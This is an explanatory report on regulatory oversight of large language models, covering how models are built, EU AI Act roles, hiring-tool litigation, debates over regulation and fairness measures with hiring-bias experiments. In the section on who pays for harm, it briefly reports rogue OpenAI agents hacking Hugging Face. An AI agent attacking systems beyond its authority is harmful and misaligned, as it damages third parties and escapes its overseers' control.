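# Regulatory Oversight of Large Language Models: Fairness, Interpretability and Unintended Effects

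## What is a large language model, and what would a regulator examine?

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. Chatbots run on these models, as do products that rank job applicants, assess borrowers or advise doctors. Regulatory oversight is the use of laws, agencies and courts to check how companies build the models and how their use affects people.

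Most oversight of large language models concerns fairness, interpretability and unintended effects. A model, or a product built on one, is unfair if it treats people worse because of a protected trait such as race, sex or age, or if its results harm one group more than others without good reason, though people disagree about how to measure this. Interpretability is how well people can work out what inside a model produced its output. An unintended effect is a harmful result that neither the company that built the model nor the organisation using it intended.

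### How a company makes a language model

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Generating a page of prose takes hundreds of these rounds.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. These start out more or less random, so the model's first predictions are too. In pre-training, the training program takes a stretch of real text, compares the model's prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. It then repeats the step on more text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens, without programmers writing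 in any facts about the world or rules for handling them.

The model learns whatever regularities its training text contains, including ones nobody wanted. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability of a male word coming next with that of a female one. A male word was more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested. Adding "competent" before the occupation nearly doubled the average male lean on their logarithmic scale, while adding "incompetent" hardly changed it. GPT-3 has since been surpassed, and the strongest public models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, but such models still start by learning to predict text.

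Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, so its maker trains it again to answer questions. People or another program grade sample answers, and this second round of training adjusts the model's parameters to favour the kind of answer that scores well. It also removes much of the offensive material that the model would otherwise reproduce. Someone has to choose the graders and write their instructions, but outsiders may learn very little about either. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, pointed out that when OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, the company withheld the model's size, data and training method, except to say that it had used human feedback. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

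### Why the same question can get different answers

The company running a product usually puts its own text, called the system prompt, before the user's question. This text might tell the model to refuse medical questions or to rate each CV from 1 to 10 against a job description. Users usually don't see it. The company can change the model's answers by rewriting one sentence of the system prompt, without changing any of the model's parameters.

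Randomness comes from how the software picks a token. Suppose a recruiter asks a model whether to interview a candidate, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4. If the software draws at random in those proportions, the same CV gets a "no" in about four runs out of ten. A setting called temperature, T, changes these probabilities. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 0.5 the figures become 0.36 and 0.16, which rescale to roughly 0.69 and 0.31. As T approaches zero, the probability of "yes" approaches one.

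An examiner learns little from running a case once and has to run it many times. A low temperature makes the answer repeatable but hides how close the decision was. For example, a candidate with a 0.49 probability of a "yes" and a candidate with a 0.01 probability would both consistently get a "no".

### Twenty weights and 175 billion

Lenders have long used a simpler tool, the credit scorecard. Imagine one with 20 weights that add points for each year in the same job, subtract points for a missed payment, and so on. The total decides whether the applicant gets the loan. Because the whole calculation is written on the card, a rejected applicant can find the line that lost her points and argue that the bank got the facts wrong. An examiner can ask why the card has a line for postcodes and tell the bank to remove it.

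GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which fill about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. These parameters are numbers rather than written rules, and no single one defines a missed payment or determines what should follow from it. The model computes its answer through 96 layers, using enormous numbers of parameters at once, so there is no individual rule to delete. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists among the model's limitations that its decisions are "not easily interpretable". Researchers have methods for looking inside such models, but none gives an applicant an explanation as plain as a line on a scorecard.

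The scorecard is also used only to assess loans, so a bank can test it on that task. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. Customers come up with many of these uses after the model is released. An examiner who tests how it summarises contracts learns almost nothing about how it rates nurses.

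### The model and the system built on it

An examiner therefore has two objects to look at, the model and the system that contains it. *Recital 97* of the AI Act, part of its explanatory preamble, describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems themselves, since they need further parts such as a user interface. The border between the two is vague because the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" with certain properties but does not define "AI model" itself.

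Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found 83 definitions of an AI system or a close equivalent and 43 of a model. In their own narrow definitions, a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture, which specifies exactly how to compute with them. A system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever configuration connects the parts.

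| Part of a hiring product | What it does | Where Sun and colleagues put it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters and architecture | Produce the probabilities | Model |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adds a small set of trained parameters for one task | Model |
| Training data | Shapes the parameters | Within the scope of the model |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | System |
| Database of company documents | Supplies text while the product runs | System |
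| Temperature | Sets how much chance enters | Outside the model, as a setting |
| Input and output filters | Block or alter text | Usually the system; arguable if the filter has trained parameters |

The distinction between a model and an app built on it has been argued in court. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a companion app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers argued that the model could already write explicit text and that their app only exposed that ability. According to Sun and colleagues, the court focused on the developers' own changes, including altered system prompts and weakened safety constraints, and held them responsible.

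A 2023 Italian case shows the opposite difficulty. The country's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly because OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for using personal data in training. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosures and ways for users to exercise their rights, which are changes to the system. The company did not say publicly whether it had removed the personal data used in earlier training, and that data had already helped to set the model's parameters. OpenAI controlled both the model and the system. If they had belonged to different firms, the authority could have directed its order at a firm that was unable to fix the problem.

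### Who answers for a rejected application?

The AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as anyone who develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The page has no definition for the person affected by a system, whom this report calls the affected person. Lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, but the consolidated text from July of that year, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, keeps the provider and deployer definitions.

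In an invented case, a 52-year-old bookkeeper applies for a job and hears within the hour that she will not get an interview. An AI company trained the language model used to screen her CV and sells access to it, which makes the company the provider of a general-purpose model. A software firm is the provider of the system, because it built the CV-screening product on that model, wrote the system prompt and chose the temperature. The employer, as the deployer, bought the product and decided that recruiters would see only candidates scoring 7 or more, so the recruiter never opened her CV.

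Each company has a defence. The AI company sold a general tool and knew nothing about this vacancy. The software firm can point to the employer's cut-off, and the employer can say that it could not see inside what it bought. The cause of her rejection might be a pattern in the pre-training text, a habit that the graders rewarded, a phrase like "digital native" in the system prompt, or the cut-off. Or she may simply have lacked a qualification the job required.

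In *Regulating Large Language Models*, a report on a 2023 meeting of 27 scholars and digital rights advocates, Friedl and Nicholas (2024) wrote that even researchers with full access to the training data and parameters find it nearly impossible to determine with certainty why a model produced a given output. It can then be unclear whether the fault lies in the data, the construction of the model, its fine-tuning or its use, which makes it hard to apply legal tests that depend on knowledge or recklessness. Friedl and Nicholas also describe how the damage can spread. If several employers use different products that share one underlying model, a bookkeeper applying to them may meet the same bias at each and will see it only as bad luck.

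It can also be unclear who holds which role. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) points to the words "has an AI system developed" in the definition of a provider. When an employer commissions a screening tool from a contractor, the Act doesn't specify how much control over the work makes the employer a provider.

An American court is now considering a real case that raises the bookkeeper's problem. According to HR Dive, Derek Mobley alleges that he was turned down for more than 100 positions at companies using screening tools from Workday, a maker of personnel software. He is suing under federal laws against discrimination by age, race and disability. The case is relevant here whether or not the tools contain a language model, because the chain of companies is the same. Workday is not the employer, and the court held that it is not an employment agency either, because nothing showed that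 it recruited candidates. But the judge accepted that Workday could plausibly be the employers' "agent" because they may have delegated to it the work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reported that in May 2025 the court provisionally let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. In June 2026 the court declined to dismiss the central claims.

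Workday's answer, filed on 10 November 2026, is close to the one the invented software firm would give. The company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions". According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that two different companies built the three disputed features, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of them. These are one side's arguments, and the hearing on them is set for 9 March 2027. Still, the last argument exposes a weakness in the applicants' position, because a rejection letter does not normally state whether software contributed to the decision.

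### The regulator's tools

Regulators and lawmakers have six main tools, which depend on one another. For example, an applicant who does not know that software scored her is unlikely to ask for an explanation of the score, let alone sue over it.

- Disclosure rules oblige a provider or deployer to reveal facts, such as what went into the training data or that an employer uses software to rank applicants.
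- Testing before release obliges a provider to show that a product meets set requirements before it goes on sale; for high-risk systems, the AI Act's term for those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, the procedure is called conformity assessment.
- An audit is an assessment against a stated standard by someone other than the team that built the model or system, and its depth depends on whether the auditor can see the parameters or only the answers.
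- Individual rights allow the affected person to demand things like notice, an explanation or a review by a human being.
- Incident reporting obliges companies to tell an authority when something has gone badly wrong, which under the AI Act includes deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights.
- Liability makes a company pay, or face some other penalty, for harm that the law lays at its door.

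## Why were regulators urged to step in, and what do opponents say?

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), who were among the first to warn about large language models, asked other researchers in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether ever larger models were necessary. They raised public policy only near the end, in a single question about whether it could effectively regulate the models' use. By 2023, legal scholars, medical researchers and people giving evidence to the British Parliament were proposing answers. Meskó and Topol (2023), in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models (or generative AI)*, argued that such complex models needed oversight that took account of "interpretability, fairness, and unintended consequences".

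### The common argument

The calls for oversight differ, but most of them rely on some or all of these premises:

- The models are opaque, so neither their users nor their makers can fully explain a particular answer.
- Companies train them on more text than anyone can check, so flaws get in unnoticed.
- A few models underlie a great many products, so one flaw can reach people in many places.
- The companies do not pay for most of the harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it.

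If all of this is true, companies left to themselves will release flawed models and fix them too slowly. But governments should act only if a regulator would do better than the companies and the courts already do, and most of the objections are about whether it would.

The premise about opacity covers both what companies don't disclose and what researchers don't understand. OpenAI knows what text it used to train GPT-4, so a legislature could order the company to publish a description of it. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) wrote in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that researchers lacked a clear understanding of how such models work and when they fail. No law can make a company disclose what it doesn't know, but a regulator can still keep the model out of decisions where people are owed an explanation.

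The premise about training text is well supported, at least for the early models. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training text by following links posted on Reddit, a discussion site. Bender and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 67% of the site's American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. They also cite researchers who later found 272,000 documents from unreliable news sites in that text, and 63,000 from forums that Reddit had banned. Crude filtering causes other problems. The makers of another large dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which removed pornography but also a lot of writing by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues use the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets that nobody described during collection and that are now too large to describe. They wanted developers to collect only as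 much text as they had the budget to document.

Bommasani and colleagues compared a widely used model to a part that goes into many cars or aeroplanes, where one manufacturing fault can affect whole industries. They also worried about repeated rejections like those the invented bookkeeper might face. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) reports experiments in which sharing training data appeared to make this problem worse. That result may not apply to sharing a model, because companies can adapt it in different ways. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that such uniformity is "not inevitable", but they still recommended legal standards for products in areas like hiring, lending and medical diagnosis. A company would have to prove that its product had certain properties, which is hard when nobody fully understands how the underlying model works.

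### Who pays for the harm?

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argued for regulation on economic grounds, because leading AI companies are under pressure to outpace one another and are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm their products do. He noted that only about 2% of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. In an early example of such harm, Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, banned answers written by ChatGPT because they looked reliable but were often wrong, and they arrived faster than anyone could check them.

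This premise holds best for harm spread thinly over many people. In hiring, there is some market and legal pressure. An employer loses out when its software rejects good candidates, and the lawsuit against Workday may yet make a vendor pay. But both depend on somebody noticing the problem. Bender and colleagues pointed out that when a language model is part of a system that classifies people, its bias is largely invisible to the system's user and the people it classifies.

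Kolt was more concerned with "algorithmic black swans", his term for rare, very large harms that are hard to predict, such as an AI system disabling critical infrastructure. He wants regulators to give the worst outcomes extra weight when they compare costs and benefits. As an invented example, suppose a failure would cost €50 billion, and a rule that prevents it costs industry €10 million a year. If the failure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, its expected cost is €50 million a year, five times the cost of the rule. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is €500,000 a year, one-twentieth of the cost of the rule.

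Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. In *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)*, Goanta, Aletras and colleagues (2023) complained that some researchers made strong predictions about the risks of AI with no scientific rigour, and that even the most thorough surveys of language model risks lacked basic methods such as a systematic literature search. They recalled the public panics over in-vitro fertilisation and genetically modified crops. Kolt could reply that the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't make the probability low. Some of the harm is also no longer hypothetical. According to a Financial Times article summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in November 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, warned that similar incidents were likely. Still, an incident of that size is weak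 evidence about the odds of a catastrophe.

### "The law already covers this"

In 2023 a lawyer used ChatGPT to write a court brief and unknowingly cited cases that did not exist. Goanta and colleagues observed that professional negligence rules already covered such conduct, and they doubted the need to treat text from a language model as a new danger.

Park (2023), in *Heterogeneity of AI-Induced Societal Harms and the Failure of Omnibus AI Laws*, turned this into a general objection. He argued that AI's harms mirror problems that already exist in the fields where people use it, so lawmakers should adapt each field's existing laws instead of writing one law for all AI. He warned of a repeat of Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, which limited road vehicles to 4 miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. He also argued that disclosure requirements can backfire. If a lender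 publishes how its scoring works, applicants will change whatever they can to gain points without becoming more likely to repay. The score then becomes less accurate and depends more on traits that people can't change, such as race and sex. This argument is persuasive for a scorecard with 20 weights but weaker for a language model, because no applicant could work out what to change from billions of parameters, although publishing them would make the model easier to copy or attack.

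Park sorts AI into four types, including models that classify people and models that generate text, and proposes different rules for each. A language model that rates CVs fits both of those types. Under his scheme, the rules for classifying people apply whenever a model is used to classify them. This defines what the employer must do, but not what obligations the model's maker has.

Existing law has gaps there. In *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models*, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) examined EU discrimination law, which covers only listed activities such as employment, education and the sale of goods and services to the public. The EU's highest court has extended it to some acts before a hiring decision, such as announcing on the radio that one would not recruit people of a certain sexual orientation, provided the link to actual recruitment is more than hypothetical. They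 concluded from this reasoning that the law may apply to a company that prepares a model specifically for hiring, but not to one that trains a model for no particular purpose. The bookkeeper rejected by a CV-screening product could therefore have a claim against the employer and perhaps the software firm, but probably none against the company that trained the model.

Medicine has a similar gap. Meskó and Topol explained that a medical regulator has to make rules for a language model only if its developer claims a medical purpose for it or someone adapts it for one. But people can still ask a general chatbot about chest pain. A 2025 review, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, found that language models were being used in medicine through this gap.

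Bean, Kirk and colleagues (2023), six researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, took a middle position in their evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into language models. They thought regulators should first clarify how existing rules apply. In theory they preferred the British approach of leaving each sector to its own regulator, because the harms are so varied and the technology moves so fast. But they cited a report that found the regulators ill-equipped for AI, and warned that people might be well protected in one sector and badly protected in another. They suggested a fee to fund the regulators' work on AI, and a market for independent audits. The objection that existing law is enough seems to me mostly right about the principles, since discrimination by software is still discrimination, but much weaker on who can enforce them and against whom.

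### Regulating models or their uses

Before 2023, regulators mostly dealt with AI designed for a single task. In April 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration's list of authorised AI medical devices had 521 entries, 392 of them for radiology. Meskó and Topol argued that language models might need their own regulatory category because they work across many fields and adapt their answers to the user during a conversation, so regulators would have to keep monitoring them after release. The idea is still current, and Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) call for "capability-based monitoring" in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*.

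Hacker and colleagues thought that regulators should focus on specific high-risk uses and mostly leave the underlying model alone. They were responding to a December 2022 draft of the AI Act, which would have applied the duties for high-risk systems to any general-purpose AI that someone might use in a high-risk way. A language model can summarise patient files or rate job, credit and insurance applications. Nearly every provider would therefore have had to analyse the risks of every such use in advance, though much of that work would have concerned products that nobody was going to build.

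Hacker and colleagues also recognized that the companies that adapt and use a model are often smaller than its maker and know less about it, so they may be unable to meet the proposed duties concerning its training data or design. They therefore wanted the law to compel the maker to share information with these companies, with courts protecting trade secrets. An injured person could claim full compensation from any of the companies responsible, so they could not send her back and forth, but no company would be liable beyond its influence over the model. This would work well for the bookkeeper, provided that the maker has the information to share. EU lawmakers eventually put duties on both the providers of models and the companies that build and use high-risk systems.

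### Compliance costs and regulatory capture

A large company can spread the cost of compliance over many more customers than a small one can. Hacker and colleagues predicted that only companies as rich as Google, Meta and Microsoft could afford the duties in the 2022 draft, and that small firms and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and alter, would drop out. They objected more to duties that ignore a company's size and role than to duties in general.

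Large companies may also shape the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee, or some other interest group, instead of the public. Goanta and colleagues gave the example of a paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the rules for general-purpose AI narrowly. They also reported that, of 303 contributions to the EU's 2021 consultation on the AI Act, 28% came from businesses and 24% from business associations, compared with 17% from non-governmental organisations and 6% from academic and research institutions. The figures cover participation, and influence on the rules is much harder to measure.

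Opponents of regulation often cite regulatory capture as a reason for fewer rules, but the OpenAI example supports the opposite conclusion, because the company was lobbying for weaker rules. Goanta and colleagues also worried about the influence of campaigners and academics, especially those with large social media followings, because politicians may mistake popularity for scientific agreement. They admitted that researchers knew little about how much this affects policy. They recommended that regulators gather evidence openly and systematically, and that computer scientists work with people who study regulation.

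### Rules that age

Early on, regulators know too little about a technology to write good rules, and by the time they know enough, the technology may have changed. Goanta and colleagues call this the Collingridge dilemma. Meskó and Topol anticipated this problem in 2023, when they warned that rules written only for text would not cover models that could also analyse images.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that laws on the risk of losing control of AI should begin by requiring transparency, which would give lawmakers the evidence to write stricter rules later. He fears that overly prescriptive laws would amount to "safety theater". Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* replies that by his own estimate powerful AI was one or two years away, which leaves governments very little time for a second round of laws. The stricter rules would also bind Amodei's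 own company, though that doesn't make him wrong.

How much this matters depends on how fast AI changes society. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to be transformative, but think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the pace of progress in the models. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had already compared AI to electricity and the internet. The three researchers want serious reform of institutions and a broad set of defences. They consider the most neglected of these to be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and recover from them. For example, an employer might have a recruiter read a random sample of the CVs its software rejected, which could catch a mistake even if nobody could explain it. The researchers set out these views while launching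 a research organisation, so the views are closer to a programme than to findings. If they are right, regulators have more time than Transformer suggests, though the bookkeeper's problem already exists.

### The dispute in November 2026

In Europe, the debate has moved from whether to regulate to whether anyone can enforce the rules. The European Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. In an open letter to the European Council, which brings together the EU's national leaders, three civil society organisations called on the EU to follow up these requests with all its powers, including evaluating models, fining companies and taking models off the market. Uuk reports that The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote the letter, joined by two members of the European Parliament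 and researchers including Stuart Russell. They also want the EU to back Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The signatories also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, such as the amount of computing power they used and the results of their evaluations, because the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on those declarations. Inspectors could probably check the computing power against a company's records. To check the evaluations, they would have to rerun the tests, which would require access to the model and staff who know how to test it. The signatories are mainly worried about cyberattacks and loss of control, but a regulator would need the same capacity to check a provider's claim that its model treats job applicants fairly.

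## Are language models fair, and by what measure?

A provider that calls its hiring product fair could mean several things, and a product can be fair in one sense but not in another. Suppose the product either selects each applicant for an interview or rejects her, and that a qualified applicant is one who would do the job well. Researchers and regulators mostly use four measures of fairness.

| Measure | What must be the same | How to calculate it |
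|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Each group's share of applicants who get an interview | Interviewed ÷ all applicants |
| Equal error rates | Each group's false negative rate and false positive rate | Qualified but rejected ÷ all qualified; unqualified but interviewed ÷ all unqualified |
| Equal precision | Each group's share of interviewed applicants who are qualified | Qualified and interviewed ÷ all interviewed |
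| Counterfactual fairness | The decision about one person, had her sex or race been different | Decision for the person as she is = decision for the same person with the trait changed |

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, call the first three demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration.

Regulators often express differences in selection rates as an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. If a product interviews 30% of the women who apply and 50% of the men, the impact ratio for women is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. The four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, so this product fails. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the threshold comes from legal precedent and tradition.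 No evidence shows that 0.8 marks unfairness any better than 0.7 or 0.9.

The four-fifths rule is also unreliable for small numbers. Suppose an employer uses a fair lottery to pick 50 people from a large pool with as many women as men. A draw of 28 men and 22 women gives an impact ratio of 0.79, which fails the rule, and nearly half of all draws would be at least that uneven.

### Treatment and impact

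American discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as when a product gives the same CV a lower score under a woman's name. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whatever the intent. For example, a product that marks down career breaks equally for everyone will probably reject more women, because more women take time off to look after children. The impact ratio can reveal this harm, but it can't show whether the employer has a good reason for caring about career breaks. The federal government has been retreating from the idea of disparate impact since 2025.

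Counterfactual fairness resembles a test for disparate treatment but is stricter. A woman applying for a job must receive the same decision she would have received if she had been a man. As a man, she might have studied a different subject and never taken a career break, so her whole CV might have been different. Anthis and colleagues note that it is often difficult to work out which facts depend on a trait such as gender, even for a single task. Researchers usually change only the name on the CV, which tests only for disparate treatment.

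### Why a product can't satisfy every measure

Simple algebra shows that the group measures conflict with one another. For a group of N applicants, the base rate p is the share who are qualified. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, and PPV is the positive predictive value, or precision.

The group has pN qualified applicants, and the product interviews pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every qualified person it interviews, it also interviews (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of unqualified people who get an interview. Dividing that by the group's (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives the false positive rate:

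FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, after Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result in 2016. Under the formula, two groups with the same precision and false negative rate but different base rates must have different false positive rates.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 500 are qualified in group A and 200 in group B. The product has a precision of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2 for both groups. In group A, it selects 400 of the qualified applicants and 100 of the 500 unqualified ones for interview, a false positive rate of 20%. In group B, it selects 160 of the qualified applicants and 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 5%. An unqualified applicant from group A is therefore four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The product also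 fails the four-fifths rule, because the selection rates are 50% and 20%, which gives an impact ratio of 0.4, well below the threshold of 0.8.

The software firm could equalise the error rates instead. If 20% of group B's unqualified applicants also got interviews, 160 unqualified applicants would be interviewed alongside the 160 qualified ones. Precision for group B would fall to 50%, and recruiters would have reason to trust recommendations of its applicants less. A more accurate product would shrink these differences, but as long as it makes mistakes, the firm has to choose which measure to satisfy, and so does any regulator that writes a fairness test into a rule.

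The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal. It also disappears if no unqualified person gets an interview, because PPV is then 1 and both false positive rates are zero. The conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.45, the false positive rates in the example would be 20% and about 16%, a difference many people would accept.

The base rates are hard to know, though. An employer doesn't find out how the people it rejected would have done in the job, and a bank doesn't find out whether the borrowers it rejected would have repaid. Ratings of past employees are a poor substitute if the managers who wrote them were prejudiced, because their prejudice then looks like a difference in ability. This is one practical reason tests of hiring tools rely so much on comparing selection rates and changing applicants' names, which don't require knowing who was qualified.

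### A general-purpose model has no single test

The conflict applies equally to credit scorecards and language models. Anthis and colleagues go further and argue that nobody can make a general-purpose language model meet even one demanding measure of fairness across its many uses.

The simplest approach would be to hide the protected trait from the model. When married couples found that the Apple Card offered the wife a much lower credit limit than her husband, Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, said that it did not base decisions on factors like gender. A bank can delete the column for sex from a table of borrowers, but ordinary text has no such column. Anthis and colleagues give the example of Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because she grew up in Portugal. Removing the country would also remove the reason she found the trip easy. Models can also guess a writer's age,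 location and sex from Reddit posts, so removing explicit labels would not be enough.

Another problem is deciding whose selection or error rates to compare. A tool that predicts reoffending usually serves one jurisdiction, so a tester can check it on the people who live there, but a general-purpose model has no such population. Anthis and colleagues cite a proof that no useful model can be fair across every population someone might apply it to.

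Some uses also require a model to treat groups differently. A model used for lending should ignore an applicant's sex, but one that assists doctors must take into account whether a patient is pregnant, and a model can't help someone write an email about sexism at work without using information about sex. Training that removes this information to make lending fairer may make the model worse at the other two tasks. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced racially diverse pictures of soldiers and politicians from periods when almost all of them were white men. The same variety might have improved a picture of "a doctor", but it made these pictures historically inaccurate.

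Finally, a system can be unfair even if each of its parts is fair. A CV-screening product might use one model to summarise applications and another to score the summaries, and separate tests of each could miss a bias that appears only when they work together.

Anthis and colleagues say that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions of fairness might avoid the problem it describes. Their argument still gives a regulator good reason to distrust any provider that calls a general-purpose model fair without saying for what use. It is a much weaker objection to testing a product with one defined use, and Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend tests for specific contexts. The product that rejected the invented bookkeeper screens applicants for a vacancy using a cut-off of 7, so an examiner can calculate its selection rates like those of any other tool.

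Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a test in *Audit Me If You Can*. They had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, predict people's professions from about 50,000 short biographies. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to someone in a given profession than to someone outside it, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The difference between two demographic groups was between about 0.02 and 0.045. With careful sampling, they could estimate this difference to within 0.02 using only about 340 queries, although an error of 0.02 is about as large as the smallest difference they found.

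### Hiring

Most of the evidence on hiring comes from correspondence experiments, which labour economists developed to study human employers. Researchers send applications that are identical except for a trait such as the race suggested by the name, and compare the replies. In the best-known example, from 2004, employers in Boston and Chicago called back applicants with distinctively white names 50% more often than those with distinctively Black names (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*). A later experiment sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points between applicants to the same employer.

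Testing the same CVs under different names avoids the conflict between fairness measures, because both groups have the same base rate. But it detects only disparate treatment. If a product marks down career breaks, it will do so under every name, and the experiment will not detect a problem.

Early experiments with language models gave contradictory results. In 2024 Gaebler and colleagues had models assess applicants for teaching jobs and found moderate differences by race and sex. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the models modestly favoured women. It also describes JobFair, another 2024 experiment, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one of three industries.

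Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan found nearly the opposite that year. They used three small open models to convert CVs and a real job description into lists of numbers, then ranked the CVs by how closely their numbers matched the job description's. Across nine occupations, CVs with white names ranked significantly higher in 85.1% of tests, and CVs with Black names ranked significantly higher in 8.6%. The rankings favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases.

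In their 2026 paper, Wilson and colleagues returned to the results for GritLM, one of the three models, and calculated impact ratios for white and Black men among the top 50 candidates for each job. The ratios averaged 0.763 and ranged from 0.042 to 1. In 55% of cases the ratio fell below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Only 21% of cases fell below a lower threshold of about 0.67, which was based on statistical significance. A fair lottery for 50 places would also often fail the four-fifths rule. The original finding of 85.1% against 8.6% is more persuasive than any of these ratios because chance would not favour one side so consistently.

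Gao and colleagues tested 14 models in the same experiment, so that differences in study design could not explain differences between models. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level vacancies, seeing one candidate at a time and answering "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, approved candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the 12 later models that completed the part of the experiment on sex favoured women.

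The impact ratios in this table follow from the callback rates and gaps that Gao and colleagues report.

| Model | Race gap, in percentage points | Impact ratio | Sex gap, in percentage points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of white names | 0.98 | 1.92 in favour of men | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 0.99 | 5.80 in favour of women | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 in favour of Black names | 0.99 | 1.85 in favour of women | 0.97 |
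| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01 in favour of Black names | 0.93 | 0.84 in favour of women | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | 1.00 | No clear gap | 1.00 |

GPT-3.5-turbo easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though it gave different answers about 1,396 pairs of candidates who differed only in their names. It accepted about 91% of candidates, so a two-point gap hardly changes the impact ratio. Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, accepted only about a quarter. Its 5.8-point gap means it accepted roughly 22% of men and 28% of women, a ratio just under four-fifths, so it fails. An examiner who relied on the impact ratio alone would have missed the bias in GPT-3.5-turbo. Favouring women or Black applicants is no defence, since rejecting a man because he is a man is also disparate treatment.

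Gao and colleagues suspect that the training after pre-training first overcorrected the bias in the models' text and later came closer to neutral. That would fit the results for OpenAI's three models in the table, but the experiment did not test it, and a single model is weak evidence about all the models released in 2023. OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, the chat model that most clearly favoured white men.

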